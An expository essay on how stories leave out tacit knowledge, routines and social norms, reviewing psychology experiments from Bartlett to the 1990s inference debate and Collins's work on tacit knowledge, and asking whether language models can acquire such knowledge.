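# Stories as a way to teach machines unstated know-how, common sense and norms

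## What a story leaves out, and why

A story recounts particular events, usually in the order they happened, and no teller includes everything. Tellers skip the steps, causes and rules they expect listeners to know, and listeners fill them in, mostly without noticing. Since the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers have tried to give machines this missing content by writing it out by hand, searching for it in large collections of text, paying people to supply it, and training systems on so much writing that they might pick some of it up. Stories seem like good teaching material because they show people doing ordinary things for understandable reasons, but tellers often have the least reason to state the knowledge that machines most lack.

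Here is a short invented story:

> Maya went to a restaurant for lunch. She ordered the soup, and it came cold. She argued with the waiter for a while. Then she picked up her coat and left without paying.

The teller has passed over nearly everything that went on in the restaurant:

- Steps: Maya sat down, looked at a menu, and waited while somebody in the kitchen filled a bowl and somebody else carried it out.
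- Physical facts: soup is a liquid and needs a container, hot food loses heat if it stands, and a coat stays where its owner put it.
- Motives: Maya was hungry. She argued because of the soup, and she left without paying because of the argument, not because she forgot.
- Norms: diners pay for what they order, and kitchens send soup out hot. A diner with cold soup may complain about it but may not throw it.

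In reconstruction, a reader or listener fills in content that a story implies but does not state. Some gaps cannot be filled this way. For example, the four sentences leave open whether Maya ate any of the soup, and two readers may picture it differently.

Reconstructing what a story leaves out takes several kinds of knowledge, whose names overlap because they sort knowledge in different ways. Commonsense knowledge is everyday knowledge about objects, people and events that adults assume other adults have, such as the fact that soup cools or the link between lunch and hunger. Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, including the order and conditions of its steps. For example, a diner orders before eating, but whether they pay before or after the meal depends on the restaurant. Tacit knowledge is whatever a person uses without stating it, even if they could state it. When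 left unstated, it includes both the knowledge that restaurants charge for food, which anyone could explain on request, and a waiter's knowledge of how to carry three full bowls through a crowded room, which the waiter probably could not explain.

A norm is a shared expectation about behavior. Descriptive norms concern what people do (diners usually pay), while prescriptive norms concern what they ought to do (diners should pay). The two agree for restaurant bills but can differ on an empty highway, where most drivers may exceed a speed limit that they would tell anyone else to obey.

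### Why tellers leave things out

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known explanation for such omissions in 1975, and he meant it for conversation in general. He proposed that people talking to each other assume each contribution will be what the purpose of the talk requires at that stage. One of the maxims that spell this out, the maxim of quantity, has two halves, which Davies (2000) quotes: "Make your contribution as informative as is required" and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required". A teller who adds that Maya's soup came in a bowl, and that the bowl stood on a table, breaks the second half.

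That second half is weaker. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, point out that Grice himself doubted it, since too much information does not obviously hinder understanding the way too little does. Speakers also break it often. They ask for "the red cup" when only one cup is in sight, and listeners often tolerate the extra word or even find the cup faster because of it.

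So it was an open question whether anyone minds when a teller states the obvious. Kravtchenko and Demberg tested this with 24 short stories about familiar activities. In one, John comes home from the grocery store and talks to his roommate Susan, who then tells a third roommate: "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Readers rated how often John usually pays, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average was about 86 without Susan's remark and 72 with it. The drop was smaller when Susan said "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier" without the exclamation mark (85 to 74), and smallest when the remark ended with a plain full stop (86 to 80). Each of these three experiments had 700 participants.

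Readers, then, treat the mention of an ordinary step as informative, and they make sense of it by changing their picture of John. The change is only partial, since a score of 72 is still far above the 48 that readers gave when the story had introduced John as broke and as someone who doesn't usually pay. The change also depends a good deal on whether the speaker seems to mean something by the remark.

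How much a speaker needs to say depends on the common ground they share with the listener. Grice brought the term into the study of language use in lectures of 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) describe it as "mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs, and mutual assumptions". Two people can hold the same belief without it being mutual. Suppose Ken and Maggy each expect to meet at the British Museum at noon. If neither knows that the other expects it, the meeting is not yet common ground, and neither can rely on it.

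Common ground can be defined exactly as an endless list: both people know a fact, both know that both know it, and so on. Nobody could hold such a list in their head. The article on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 30 propositions for two people after four levels, and more than 11,000 for a group of ten. The philosopher David Lewis offered a finite definition in 1969. Under his definition, a fact is common ground if it rests on a shared basis, such as a spoken agreement, that meets two conditions. Each person must know that the basis holds, and the basis must indicate to each of them both the fact and that the others know the basis holds.

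Ken and Maggy share knowledge because they went through something together, while the teller and listener of the story about Maya's soup share it only because both belong to a society with restaurants. The encyclopedia article calls this second kind of knowledge communal. Writers depend on it almost entirely. A friend across the table can look puzzled and get an explanation, but a reporter or novelist has to guess what absent readers know. Herman Melville wrote *Moby Dick* for people who shared a lot of ordinary nineteenth-century knowledge, which readers today must find elsewhere or do without. The same is true of any reader the writer did not have in mind, including machines, since most of the writing that now trains them was meant for people.

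Some experimental evidence suggests that tellers adjust to the listener in this way. Lockridge and Brennan (2002), in *Addressees' needs influence speakers' early syntactic choices*, had people retell stories to listeners, only some of whom could see a picture of the main action and the tool involved. Speakers were more likely to mention an unusual tool when the listener had no picture.

### What makes an event worth telling

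Quantity and common ground explain why a teller leaves out the bowl, but not why anyone tells the story at all, and that choice shapes the omissions just as strongly. The sociolinguist William Labov, who recorded ordinary people talking about the most serious events of their lives, argued in a 1997 essay that a story needs at least one reportable event. A story takes up more of a conversation than a normal turn of talk, and without such an event listeners won't grant the extra room and the teller risks the reply "So what?". The most reportable event is the one that is least common in the story and matters most to the people in it.

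Labov then gives a procedure for building the rest of the story. The teller starts from the most reportable event, asks how it happened, then asks the same about its cause, and keeps working backwards until the answer would be "that's the kind of thing we always (usually) do". The story opens at that point, and the teller leaves out whatever led up to it. Labov admits that he has no direct evidence that tellers follow these steps in this order; he derives them from his definitions. But the stopping point is easy to find in his example, a story Harold Shambaugh told him in 1970 about how a Norwegian sailor had cut Shambaugh's throat in a bar in Buenos Aires. Shambaugh began with himself and his shipmates sitting at a table, drinking. He did not explain why they were there, because sailors in port do that and he assumed his listener knew it.

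The same story has a more troublesome gap. The Norwegian had complained that Shambaugh was sitting with his woman, which Shambaugh dismissed as "junk". Labov compares this with an interview with a young man from Liverpool, who described how men would leave their girlfriends with friends while they stood at the bar, and how a stranger who chatted to one of these women could end up in a fight. If a similar norm applied in Buenos Aires, the Norwegian would have thought his complaint was fair. That norm may have driven the whole event, and Shambaugh left it out because he did not see it, so common ground cannot explain the omission. A learner who took his account as complete would conclude that some sailors attack people for no reason.

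The psychologist Bruner (1991) argues in *The Narrative Construction of Reality* that behind every story lies a script, a stored sequence of the usual events, roles and objects in a familiar situation. Programmers had already turned scripts into a data structure by then. Bruner considers the script for eating in a restaurant necessary background, but calls a bare run through it "pointless". He argues that a story worth telling has to show how somebody or something departed from the script. On this view, Maya's lunch becomes a story if the soup arrives cold, and a better story if she walks out.

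If Bruner is right, stories reveal norms by showing them broken. The phrase "left without paying" mentions a step that an uneventful story would have skipped. Labov and his colleague Joshua Waletzky noticed more generally in the 1960s that tellers show why an event matters by comparing it with something that did not happen, using negatives, conditionals and futures. But a breach alone does not show whether the norm concerns what people should do or only what usually happens. Snow in July, for example, breaks only the second kind. A listener who doesn't already know that leaving without paying is wrong as well as rare needs some sign of disapproval from the teller or the characters to learn it.

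Both accounts have limits. Labov concedes that people with time to spare will tell each other thoroughly banal stories. Bruner adds that breaches are often stock situations, such as the betrayed wife or the swindled innocent, so the norms revealed this way are probably the ones that storytellers like to see broken.

### A worked example: paying the bill

An example with an illustrative rule and illustrative numbers shows how this affects a learner. Surprisal measures how unexpected an outcome is. It equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the outcome's probability and is measured in bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of exactly 1 bit. Suppose that a teller mentions an outcome only if its surprisal exceeds 1 bit, meaning that it happens less than half the time. Suppose also that 1,000 restaurant visits appear in stories for unrelated reasons, such as a marriage proposal or a kitchen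 fire.

| Outcome | Visits | Surprisal | Does the teller mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diner pays | 980 | 0.03 bits | No |
| The diner does not pay | 20 | 5.6 bits | Yes |

Suppose that stories describe 1,000 restaurant visits, of which 20 mention that the customer didn't pay and 980 don't mention payment at all. A learner that only counts mentions concludes that people in restaurants never pay. A learner that knows storytellers leave out the likelier outcome counts the 980 visits as paid and recovers the true figure of 98 percent.

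The second learner needs the silent visits as well as the rule, but real collections of text do not include all of these visits, because most dull lunches are never written about. If only 200 of the 980 had been written down, along with all 20 scandals, the same reasoning would give 200 out of 220, or 91 percent.

If nobody ever failed to pay, the surprisal of paying would be zero and no story would mention it. Knowing that stories leave out what is expected would no longer help, because the learner could infer only that the expected thing happened, not what it was. The stories would read the same if restaurants gave their food away. The learner would have to learn from another source that customers pay, such as eating in restaurants, asking somebody, or seeing a menu with prices.

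Storytellers don't always follow the rule. Kravtchenko and Demberg note that they also mention ordinary steps to mark time ("after she entered the restaurant, she..."). A learner that counts how often events are mentioned would pick up something from these. But people still tend to mention the unusual, even when talking to small children. Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky (2020), in *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*, examined nearly 2,000 different adjective-noun pairs in parents' talk to their children and found that the adjectives mostly picked out atypical features, as in "purple carrot". Researchers who work with large collections of text use the term "reporting bias" for the resulting gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

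The learner who knows the telling rule has also been modeled formally. *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning* describes a mathematical model of a listener who works out in a single step both what a speaker means and how habitual the event is. The model reproduces the kind of inference that readers made about John and the cashier.

### Machines as learners

The machines that matter most here learn from text or from reward. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers first train it on very large collections of writing, which is called pretraining, and may then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of texts they have chosen. In reinforcement learning, an agent, which is a program that acts in a real or simulated setting, tries things out and adjusts its behavior to collect as much numerical reward as it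 can.

Training a language model to predict text rewards it for matching what writers wrote, including what they left out. This makes the model similar to a learner who counts mentions, though with enough text it could also learn the regularities that writers leave unstated. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and they must be clear about what they test, because success with unstated content can mean any of three things.

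A system may understand a story, know the unstated fact or norm behind it, or act on that norm, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. A system that understands the story can answer why Maya left without paying. One that knows the fact and the norm can state, apart from any story, that diners usually pay and that they should. One that acts on the norm pays for lunch when sent out to buy it. A program can answer questions about Maya from a restaurant script that somebody typed in, yet fail at every subject outside that script. An agent can correctly say that diners should pay and still leave without paying if that brings more reward, just as people can break norms they know, as Maya did.

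## How readers supply what is missing: experiments from 1932 to the 1990s

People fill in what a story leaves out every day, and psychologists have studied this for almost a century. Much of the evidence comes from memory experiments, in which a person reads a story, waits, and writes down what they remember, and the researcher looks for things the story never contained. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made this method famous in his 1932 book *Remembering*. He asked 20 people in England to read a short Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", twice and write it out from memory 15 minutes later. He then asked them to write it out again at irregular intervals, in a few cases after several years.

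In the tale, some men in a canoe persuade a young man to join a raid up the river. Somebody shoots him, but he feels nothing, and he realizes that the men he came with are ghosts. He goes home and tells people about the fight. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies. The story never explains the black thing or the painless wound.

Bartlett's readers made the tale more ordinary as they recalled it. Canoes became boats, and seal hunting became fishing. In one reader's version after 20 hours, which the web page *War of the Ghosts* reprints from Bartlett's book, one young man refuses to go "on the ground of family ties", and during the fighting a cry goes up that the enemy are ghosts. The reader kept the ghosts but moved them to the other side, so nothing connects them with the other young man's strange death. Bartlett argued that people fit a story into a schema, an organized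 body of past experience, rather than storing it word for word. They later rebuild the story from the schema and whatever details they still remember.

Bartlett printed individual retellings and did no statistics, and for decades other researchers failed to reproduce his result. Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson reported in 1967 that readers changed the story much less when the experimenters insisted on strict accuracy, so some of Bartlett's readers may have been knowingly guessing. In 1999 Bergman and Roediger reproduced the effect in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, following his procedure closely and testing the same people after 15 minutes, a week and, where possible, six months. Readers recalled less as time passed, and distortions made up a growing share of what they did recall. Wheeler and Roediger concluded in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*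 that the length of the gaps between tests is the main reason some experimenters find that recall gets worse over repeated tests and others find that it improves.

People sometimes recall what they read accurately and in detail. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that Bartlett himself gave several examples. The conditions he tested also encouraged readers to fill in details, because the story was odd, the wait before recall was long and there was little pressure to be exact.

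### Knowledge that readers have but do not use

Bartlett's readers lacked the background for the tale. In 1972, John Bransford and Marcia Johnson showed that people can also fail to understand a text when they have all the knowledge it requires. They used a passage about washing clothes that never mentions clothes or washing. Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* reprints a version that begins: "The procedure is actually quite simple. First you arrange things into different groups."

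Bransford and Johnson read the passage to 52 people. They told 18 of them the topic beforehand, told 17 the topic afterwards but before the memory test, and never told the other 17. Those who knew the topic in advance rated their understanding at 4.5 on a seven-point scale and recalled 5.8 of the passage's 18 ideas on average. Those who were never told gave a rating of 2.3 and recalled 2.8 ideas. Those who were told afterwards did no better, giving a rating of 2.1 and recalling 2.7 ideas.

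Presumably all 52 people knew how laundry works, so the groups differed only in whether and when something brought that knowledge to mind. In the story about Maya's lunch, the cue is the word "restaurant" in the first sentence. The cue also has to come early enough. Learning the topic did not help people who had already taken in the sentences as a string of vague instructions.

A companion experiment showed that seeing the objects in a story beforehand helps little without knowing how they work together. Fifty people heard a passage, again in language too vague to follow, about a man serenading a woman in a tall building through a loudspeaker held up by balloons. Ten who first saw a picture of the scene recalled 8 of 14 ideas. Ten others first saw a picture with the same man, woman, balloons and loudspeaker in a different arrangement, and recalled only 4, hardly more than people who saw no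 picture.

### Remembering steps that nobody wrote down

Most stories name their topic early, so readers can draw on what they know about the routine. In *Scripts in Memory for Text* (1979), Bower, Black and Turner set out to measure both this knowledge and its effect on memory. They borrowed the idea of a script, or knowledge of a routine, from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who had developed it partly for computer programs. If scripts exist in people's heads, people from the same culture should largely agree about what the scripts contain.

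It was hard to get people to write a script down. When the researchers asked students for a completely common, boring story about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, the students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures, or complained about the delays in the waiting room. Labov and Bruner would expect this, since people asked for a story look for something worth telling. The researchers had to drop the word "story" and ask for a list of about 20 actions in order.

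The lists agreed closely. Each of the 161 Stanford students wrote about one of five activities. The 33 who wrote about eating in a restaurant mentioned 730 actions in all, and only four of these were mentioned by just one student. The researchers then split each group in half and compared how often the two halves mentioned each action. The correlations ran from 0.80 to 0.88, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Over half of the restaurant group listed being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Paying the bill was among the most common items when students were asked directly for the actions, though someone telling a story would normally skip it.

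Even so, the students left out some actions, writing that a diner eats his soup but not that he dips the spoon, lifts it and blows on it. Bower and colleagues attributed this to Grice's rule against saying too much, which the students seem to have followed even when explicitly asked for dull detail. The students also all attended one American university, so their agreement does not show how far other people would share their script.

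To test how scripts affect memory, the researchers gave 18 students in Sacramento 18 short stories based on nine routines. Each story was about eight lines long and left out some of the routine's usual steps. After a 20-minute task, the students tried to write out each story as exactly as they could. When they had read only one story about a routine, they recalled about 4.2 actions from it, of which 0.8, or 19 percent, were script steps that the story had not stated. The share was 31 percent when they had read two stories about variants of the same routine, such as visits to a doctor and a dentist, and 28 percent when they had read three.

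A second group, 45 Stanford students, rated how sure they were that they had read particular sentences in the stories, from 1 (very sure they had not) to 7 (very sure they had).

| Type of sentence | One story per routine | Three stories per routine |
|---|---|---|
| Step that the story stated | 5.46 | 5.59 |
| Usual step that the story did not state | 3.91 | 4.81 |
| Plausible but false statement | 1.71 | 1.86 |

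With one story, readers were on average unsure whether they had read the unstated steps, and with three they leaned towards thinking they had. They could still tell these steps apart from the ones they had actually read. Some of their answers can fairly be called false memories, but on average readers were much less certain than that term suggests.

Bower and colleagues preferred to explain the rise from one column to the next as follows. The reader stores the steps that the story states and leaves the rest in a general script for visiting a health professional. Every story about such a visit makes that shared script more active. When somebody later asks whether John checked in at the desk, the reader may find no record of it but a very active step in the script, and conclude that they must have read it. They preferred this account because, if a reader completed the whole script while reading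 each story and stored the result, John's visit to the doctor would be stored separately from Bill's visit to the dentist, and there would be no reason for one story to affect memory of the other.

A small result fits this account. Readers were more willing to accept that a nurse had checked John's blood pressure if they had also read other stories from the same group, such as one where a hygienist X-rayed Bill's teeth. The two actions have little in common except their place in the routine. The researchers noticed the effect only after collecting the data, and they warned that they had not balanced the materials for this comparison.

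When a story gave some steps of a script out of order, readers also tended to recall them in the usual order. This would correct a careless account of a familiar procedure, but it would introduce errors if the procedure really was unusual. Readers remembered departures from the script more often than routine steps when the departures got in the way of a character's goal.

### Filling in from the wrong background

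A script helps a reader only if the storyteller had the same one in mind. In a study published in 1979, Margaret Steffensen, Chitra Joag-Dev and Richard Anderson tested what happens when the two scripts differ. Adults from India and the United States read two letters, one about an Indian wedding and one about an American wedding. After each letter, they did an unrelated task to clear their short-term memory, then rewrote the letter from memory as closely as they could.

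Both groups read the letter about their own culture faster and recalled more of it correctly, according to the summary in Steffensen (1981), *Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension*. They also added more details that suited the culture but were not in the letter. With the foreign letter, they made more mistakes that seriously changed its meaning. Both groups filled in what the letters left unsaid, and much of the difference between their readings of the two letters was in whether the additions were right.

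In *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension*, Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues (1981) consider this firmer evidence than experiments like Bartlett's. When a story is foreign to everyone in a study, it may simply be harder to follow. Here each letter was foreign to one group and familiar to the other, so a letter's difficulty alone cannot explain the result.

The best-known mistake came from an Indian reader of the American letter, which mentioned that the bride wore her grandmother's wedding dress, giving her something old and something borrowed. The reader recalled that the dress was too old and out of fashion. This reader had understood the sentence and seen that it needed an evaluation, but did not know that an American bride may wear an old dress on purpose. So the reader supplied a judgment from a different norm about what brides should wear, and that judgment fit the words.

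American readers can likewise misread the Indian letter, which says that the marriage "was arranged only a month ago". Steffensen expects them to take the phrase as they would in a letter about an American wedding, presumably as a remark about the planning. When they reach the bridegroom's request to see his fiancée before the wedding, they must either rethink what they have read or ignore the detail. If they ignore it, they may never suspect that they have misread the letter.

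Reynolds and colleagues looked for the same effect within one country. They gave a letter about an incident in a school lunch line to 186 eighth-grade students, 55 from mainly Black schools in Chicago and 131 from mainly white schools in Chicago and a small Illinois town. The boys in the letter are "sounding", a game of ritual insults, also called playing the dozens, that was common among Black teenage boys. Black students more often summarized the incident as verbal play, and white students more often as a fight. One white student recalled the letter's statement that the dozens were flying as "Then the fists were flying by the dozens."

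The difference was smaller than that example suggests. Many Black students also read the incident as a fight, and when rating possible inferences from the letter, both groups found those about fighting more likely. The letter calls the scene a riot, and the researchers thought the materials needed improvement.

Readers do not always notice that they have chosen an interpretation. Reynolds and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment by Anderson and others in which music students and physical education students read a passage that could be about wrestling or a prison break. The physical education students usually read it as wrestling and the music students as a prison break. Most said no other reading had occurred to them, although more people noticed one in later versions of the experiment. This is a serious problem for someone trying to learn about an unfamiliar society from its stories, because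 a wrong reconstruction can feel as complete as a right one.

### How much do readers infer while they read?

Memory experiments cannot easily show when people add the missing material, because a reader may infer an unstated event either while reading or only during the test (Bellezza and Bower, 1981). In the 1990s this question of timing became a dispute over how much readers infer when nobody asks them to.

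Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff argued in *Inference During Reading* (1992) that readers infer rather little. Under their minimalist hypothesis, a reader with no special goal or strategy automatically makes only inferences that rest on quickly available information or connect statements within a sentence or two of each other. Arthur Graesser, Murray Singer and Tom Trabasso disagreed in *Constructing Inferences During Narrative Text Comprehension* (1994). Under their constructionist theory, readers keep trying to explain why things happen and why the writer mentions them, and to understand the story as a coherent whole. They stop only if the text seems incoherent, they lack the background knowledge to understand it, or they are reading for another purpose, such as proofreading.

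The difference is easier to see in Maya's story, to which the table applies both theories.

| Possible inference | Minimalist hypothesis | Constructionist theory |
|---|---|---|
| "She" is Maya | Yes | Yes |
| Maya argued because the soup was cold | Yes, it links neighboring sentences | Yes |
| She left without paying as a protest | Only if it comes to mind easily | Yes, it explains her action |
| She was angry | Only if it comes to mind easily | Yes |
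| A waiter carried the soup from the kitchen | Normally no | Normally no |
| The restaurant will call the police | Normally no | Normally no |

Researchers tested such predictions by showing a single word right after a text and timing the response. In a 1986 experiment by McKoon and Ratcliff, people read about an actress who fell from the fourteenth story, then decided whether the word "dead" had appeared in the text. Readers who had already inferred her death should find it hard to say no. Some did, but the effect depended on which word appeared as a cue just before the test. McKoon and Ratcliff concluded that readers had stored something vague, perhaps only that something bad had happened.

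The choice of test also mattered. In a lexical decision test, people decide whether a string of letters is a word, and they can answer faster by checking whether it fits what they have just read. A quick response may therefore reflect an inference that the test prompted. In a naming test, people read the word aloud, which leaves less room for checking. George Potts, Janice Keenan and Jonathan Golding compared the two in 1988, using texts such as one in which an angry husband throws a delicate vase at a wall. In the naming test, readers were quicker to say "broke" when the next sentence mentioned the cost of replacing the vase, which makes no sense unless it broke. When the text only made the breakage likely, the advantage disappeared. This favors the view that readers infer what they need to connect sentences and do not routinely predict what comes next.

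Other results fit the constructionist view better. Debra Long, Golding and Graesser found in 1992 that readers responded faster to words for a character's larger goal than to words for the small actions that would carry it out. Readers seemed to infer why characters acted much more than how. In 1993 Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien had people read about a woman called Mary who orders a cheeseburger. Readers slowed down at this sentence if a passage several sentences earlier had described her as a strict vegetarian, even though the order made sense given the sentences just before it. If readers connected only neighboring statements, they would not have noticed the contradiction.

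A minimalist can reply that the cheeseburger brought the vegetarian back to mind automatically, without any search for an explanation. The two sides have moved closer since 1994. Many researchers now accept that new sentences passively reactivate related memories and knowledge, and that readers may then do more deliberate work, depending on how much coherence they want. Paul van den Broek and colleagues found in 2001 that the purpose of reading matters too. Students who read to study produced more explanations and predictions as they thought aloud, while those who read for entertainment produced more opinions and loose associations. Researchers still disagree about how much of the inferring is automatic and under what conditions readers make predictions.

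Both theories agree about the table's waiter row. Readers do not normally infer the tools and small steps behind an action unless the text or a question requires it. Someone reading about Maya probably never thinks of the walk from the kitchen, though they could describe it at once if asked. So people understand a story without fully reconstructing what the teller left out. To fill in a missing detail, they need the relevant knowledge beforehand, a cue that brings it to mind in time, and a reason to draw the inference. Without such a reason, they do not work out most of the procedure behind an everyday story.

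## What people learn from stories: craft knowledge and norms

People who lack the knowledge to fill in what a story leaves out might still learn it from other stories, but the memory experiments do not show whether they can.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a general reason to doubt that words alone can teach a skill. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he observed that cyclists keep their balance by following a rule that hardly any of them know. A rider who starts to tip steers into the fall. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at 20 kilometers an hour it needs to be only a quarter as sharp as at 10. A beginner who memorizes this rule will still fall off. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi stated the general point as "we can know more than we can tell".

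His explanation was that people attend from many small clues to the whole they form. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) illustrates this with a portrait of the American journalist Ida B. Wells made up of photographs of other women. Viewers see Wells's face until they look at the photographs one by one. People who try to spell out the clues behind a skill have the same trouble, because a clue no longer works as it did in the background once they examine it, and they always miss some clues. Not all tacit knowledge resists explanation in this way.

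### A laser that nobody built from the instructions

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how physicists in Britain learned to build the TEA laser, a small gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later added five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on somebody who had worked there.

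One obstacle was the length of a wire. The laser needed a heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge, connected to its top electrode. Collins explains in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench. This required a long wire, which had too much inductance (opposition to changes in current) for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser copied its metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode. Collins and Thorne (2026) point out in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that people could copy the frame simply because the other group did it that way, without understanding inductance.

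Explicit information could also mislead. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Some physicists who received the equations found the electrodes impossible to make. But another British laboratory had made working electrodes by filing them roughly to shape, and an American one had made them from lengths of aluminum banister rail.

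Some scientists held information back from their articles, so the articles were not a fair test of what writing can convey. One told Collins that he always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins also did not claim that no one could ever build the laser from published sources. A later article gave scale drawings and even part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to follow it, though its staff had first phoned the authors to check the tolerances. Visitors to laboratories with working lasers often went home, failed, and had to go back, because the scientists there did not know which details mattered either.

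### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins separated three things that he thought he and others had conflated. He summarizes them in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could state but has not, for ordinary reasons. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that the listener needs it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". The wire is an example, and Collins now thinks that much of what the laser builders learned from one another is too.

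Somatic tacit knowledge is knowing how to do things with the body, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins believes that science could in principle make this explicit too, and that the only reason riders cannot use the physics of balance is that they cannot calculate quickly enough. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) disputes this, arguing that such knowledge has a structure that nobody could write down, however much time or computing power they had. Polanyi's account of clues suggests the same conclusion.

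Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic, where a cyclist has to understand unstated conventions that vary by place and period. In an extract from his writing on the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins says these conventions are impossible to describe in moment-to-moment detail.

A single job usually involves all three. Collins argues that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but that judging whether the finished bread is acceptable depends on standards the baker shares with other people.

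A story could carry relational knowledge completely, since words are enough to express it, but only if the teller thinks to include it. A physicist whose laser works has no reason to mention its short wire, unless the laser first failed for a month because the wire was too long. If Labov is right that a story needs a reportable event, accounts of things going wrong should carry more of this knowledge than accounts of things going right. Somatic knowledge is harder to convey because the learner still has to practice, though a story can tell them what to try or watch for. For collective knowledge, a story can show one person's judgment in one situation, such as a driver's anger at a cyclist who pushed in. The listener then has to work out how widely that judgment applies, which is much easier for people who already live in the society.

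### Photocopiers and army officers

The anthropologist Julian Orr saw photocopier technicians use stories about failures in this way when he joined them on service calls, and he described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). Their employer's manuals gave step-by-step procedures for finding faults, but these helped only with faults the manuals' writers had foreseen. In one case, a technician and the specialist he had called in faced a machine whose error codes did not fit its behavior. They spent hours running tests and telling each other about other machines that had gone wrong, until they reached a diagnosis that explained what they saw and gave them a new story to tell their colleagues.

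An outsider would have learned much less from these stories. The technicians told them in fragments, leaving out whatever anyone in the trade would know about the machine. The stories passed relational knowledge between people who already knew most of the rest. Orr observed the technicians at work but did not compare those who had heard a particular story with those who had not. His book therefore describes how they used stories but does not measure how much the stories improved their repairs.

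Jennifer Hedlund and colleagues measured tacit knowledge about leadership in the US Army, in research published as *Identifying and Assessing Tacit Knowledge* (2003). They asked officers for stories about experiences that had taught them something about leading, and told them to leave official doctrine aside. They then condensed the lessons into conditional rules. Robert Sternberg, a psychologist on the team, and his co-workers had earlier illustrated such a rule with an employee who has bad news for the boss. If it is Monday morning, rain spoiled the boss's golf the day before, and the staff all seem nervous, the employee should wait.

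The team used the officers' lessons to build questionnaires for leaders of platoons, companies and battalions. Each item described a situation and several possible responses, and officers rated how good each response was. Their scores depended on how closely their ratings matched those of officers the army regarded as highly capable. Among the more than 500 leaders who took part, those with better scores tended to get better leadership ratings from superiors or peers, even after the researchers allowed for verbal ability.

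The relationship was weak, however. For platoon leaders and company commanders, the correlations were around 0.2 or lower, so the scores accounted for at most about 4 percent of the variation in ratings. The correlation was higher for battalion commanders, but there were only about 30 of them. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson reviewed the group's wider research in 2003 and argued that it gave much less support to a separate "practical intelligence" than the group claimed.

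Even a strong correlation would not have shown whether officers learn from stories. The officers had learned from experience, and the researchers used their stories to find out what they knew. Nobody in the study gave the stories to inexperienced officers to see if those officers led better afterwards. The study does show that asking for a story can bring out knowledge that people do not usually state. Much of this knowledge is therefore relational in Collins's sense, although knowing when a boss is in the wrong mood for bad news probably draws on collective knowledge as well.

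### Can a machine pick up collective knowledge?

Collins thinks machines lack collective knowledge because it belongs to groups and people acquire it by taking part in them. He doubts any list of rules could replace this, since people who know a rule also know when they may break it. Collins and Thorne contrast greetings with salutes. A soldier can salute with the same movement every time, but someone who greets everybody in exactly the same way will eventually seem hostile, foreign or mad. In the 2010 extract on Knowledge Problem, Collins called the conventions of traffic "unknowable to any entity but humans".

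Language models fit this argument less neatly than older programs did, because they learn from what people write rather than from rules a programmer typed in. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that this is much closer to how people become members of a society, but he thinks the early part is missing. Small children learn from a few people they trust, who use the same word for the same object every day, and he speculates that this is how children first get the idea of truth. A language model begins with the internet, where honest and dishonest people write equally fluently, and its developers correct it afterwards by having people rank its answers.

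Collins adds a thought experiment to show that his argument does not depend on machines lacking consciousness. He imagines a newborn who can read and whose only introduction to the world is the internet. The child would be conscious, but he thinks it would never form a stable picture of the world either.

In his other example, he sent some gravitational wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. They said no, because they had never heard of the author or the journal and something about the style seemed wrong. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking to each other in small groups, which language models cannot join. They concede that a model might reach the same verdict from the published record, because fringe ideas are rare in it. But radical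 new ideas that turn out to be right are also rare in it, so a purely statistical test would reject them too.

Self-driving cars are the most awkward case for Collins. He had argued that computers would never drive through traffic to a destination because this takes social knowledge, but Lowney points out that they now do. The problem is worse because Collins treats a machine's success at a human task as a sign that people can make the knowledge behind it explicit. Either driving in traffic takes less of this social knowledge than he thought, or the cars can drive without it.

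Lowney himself objects to Collins drawing the line at society at all, not just to his view of which skills are special. He argues that living bodies already combine clues in ways that nobody can fully spell out, and that neural networks, the learning systems that underlie language models, do too. A network's designers can watch it perform a skill without being able to read the skill off its internal connections. If he is right, building a machine that can do something does not make the knowledge explicit, and Collins loses his reason for separating bodily skill from social understanding so sharply.

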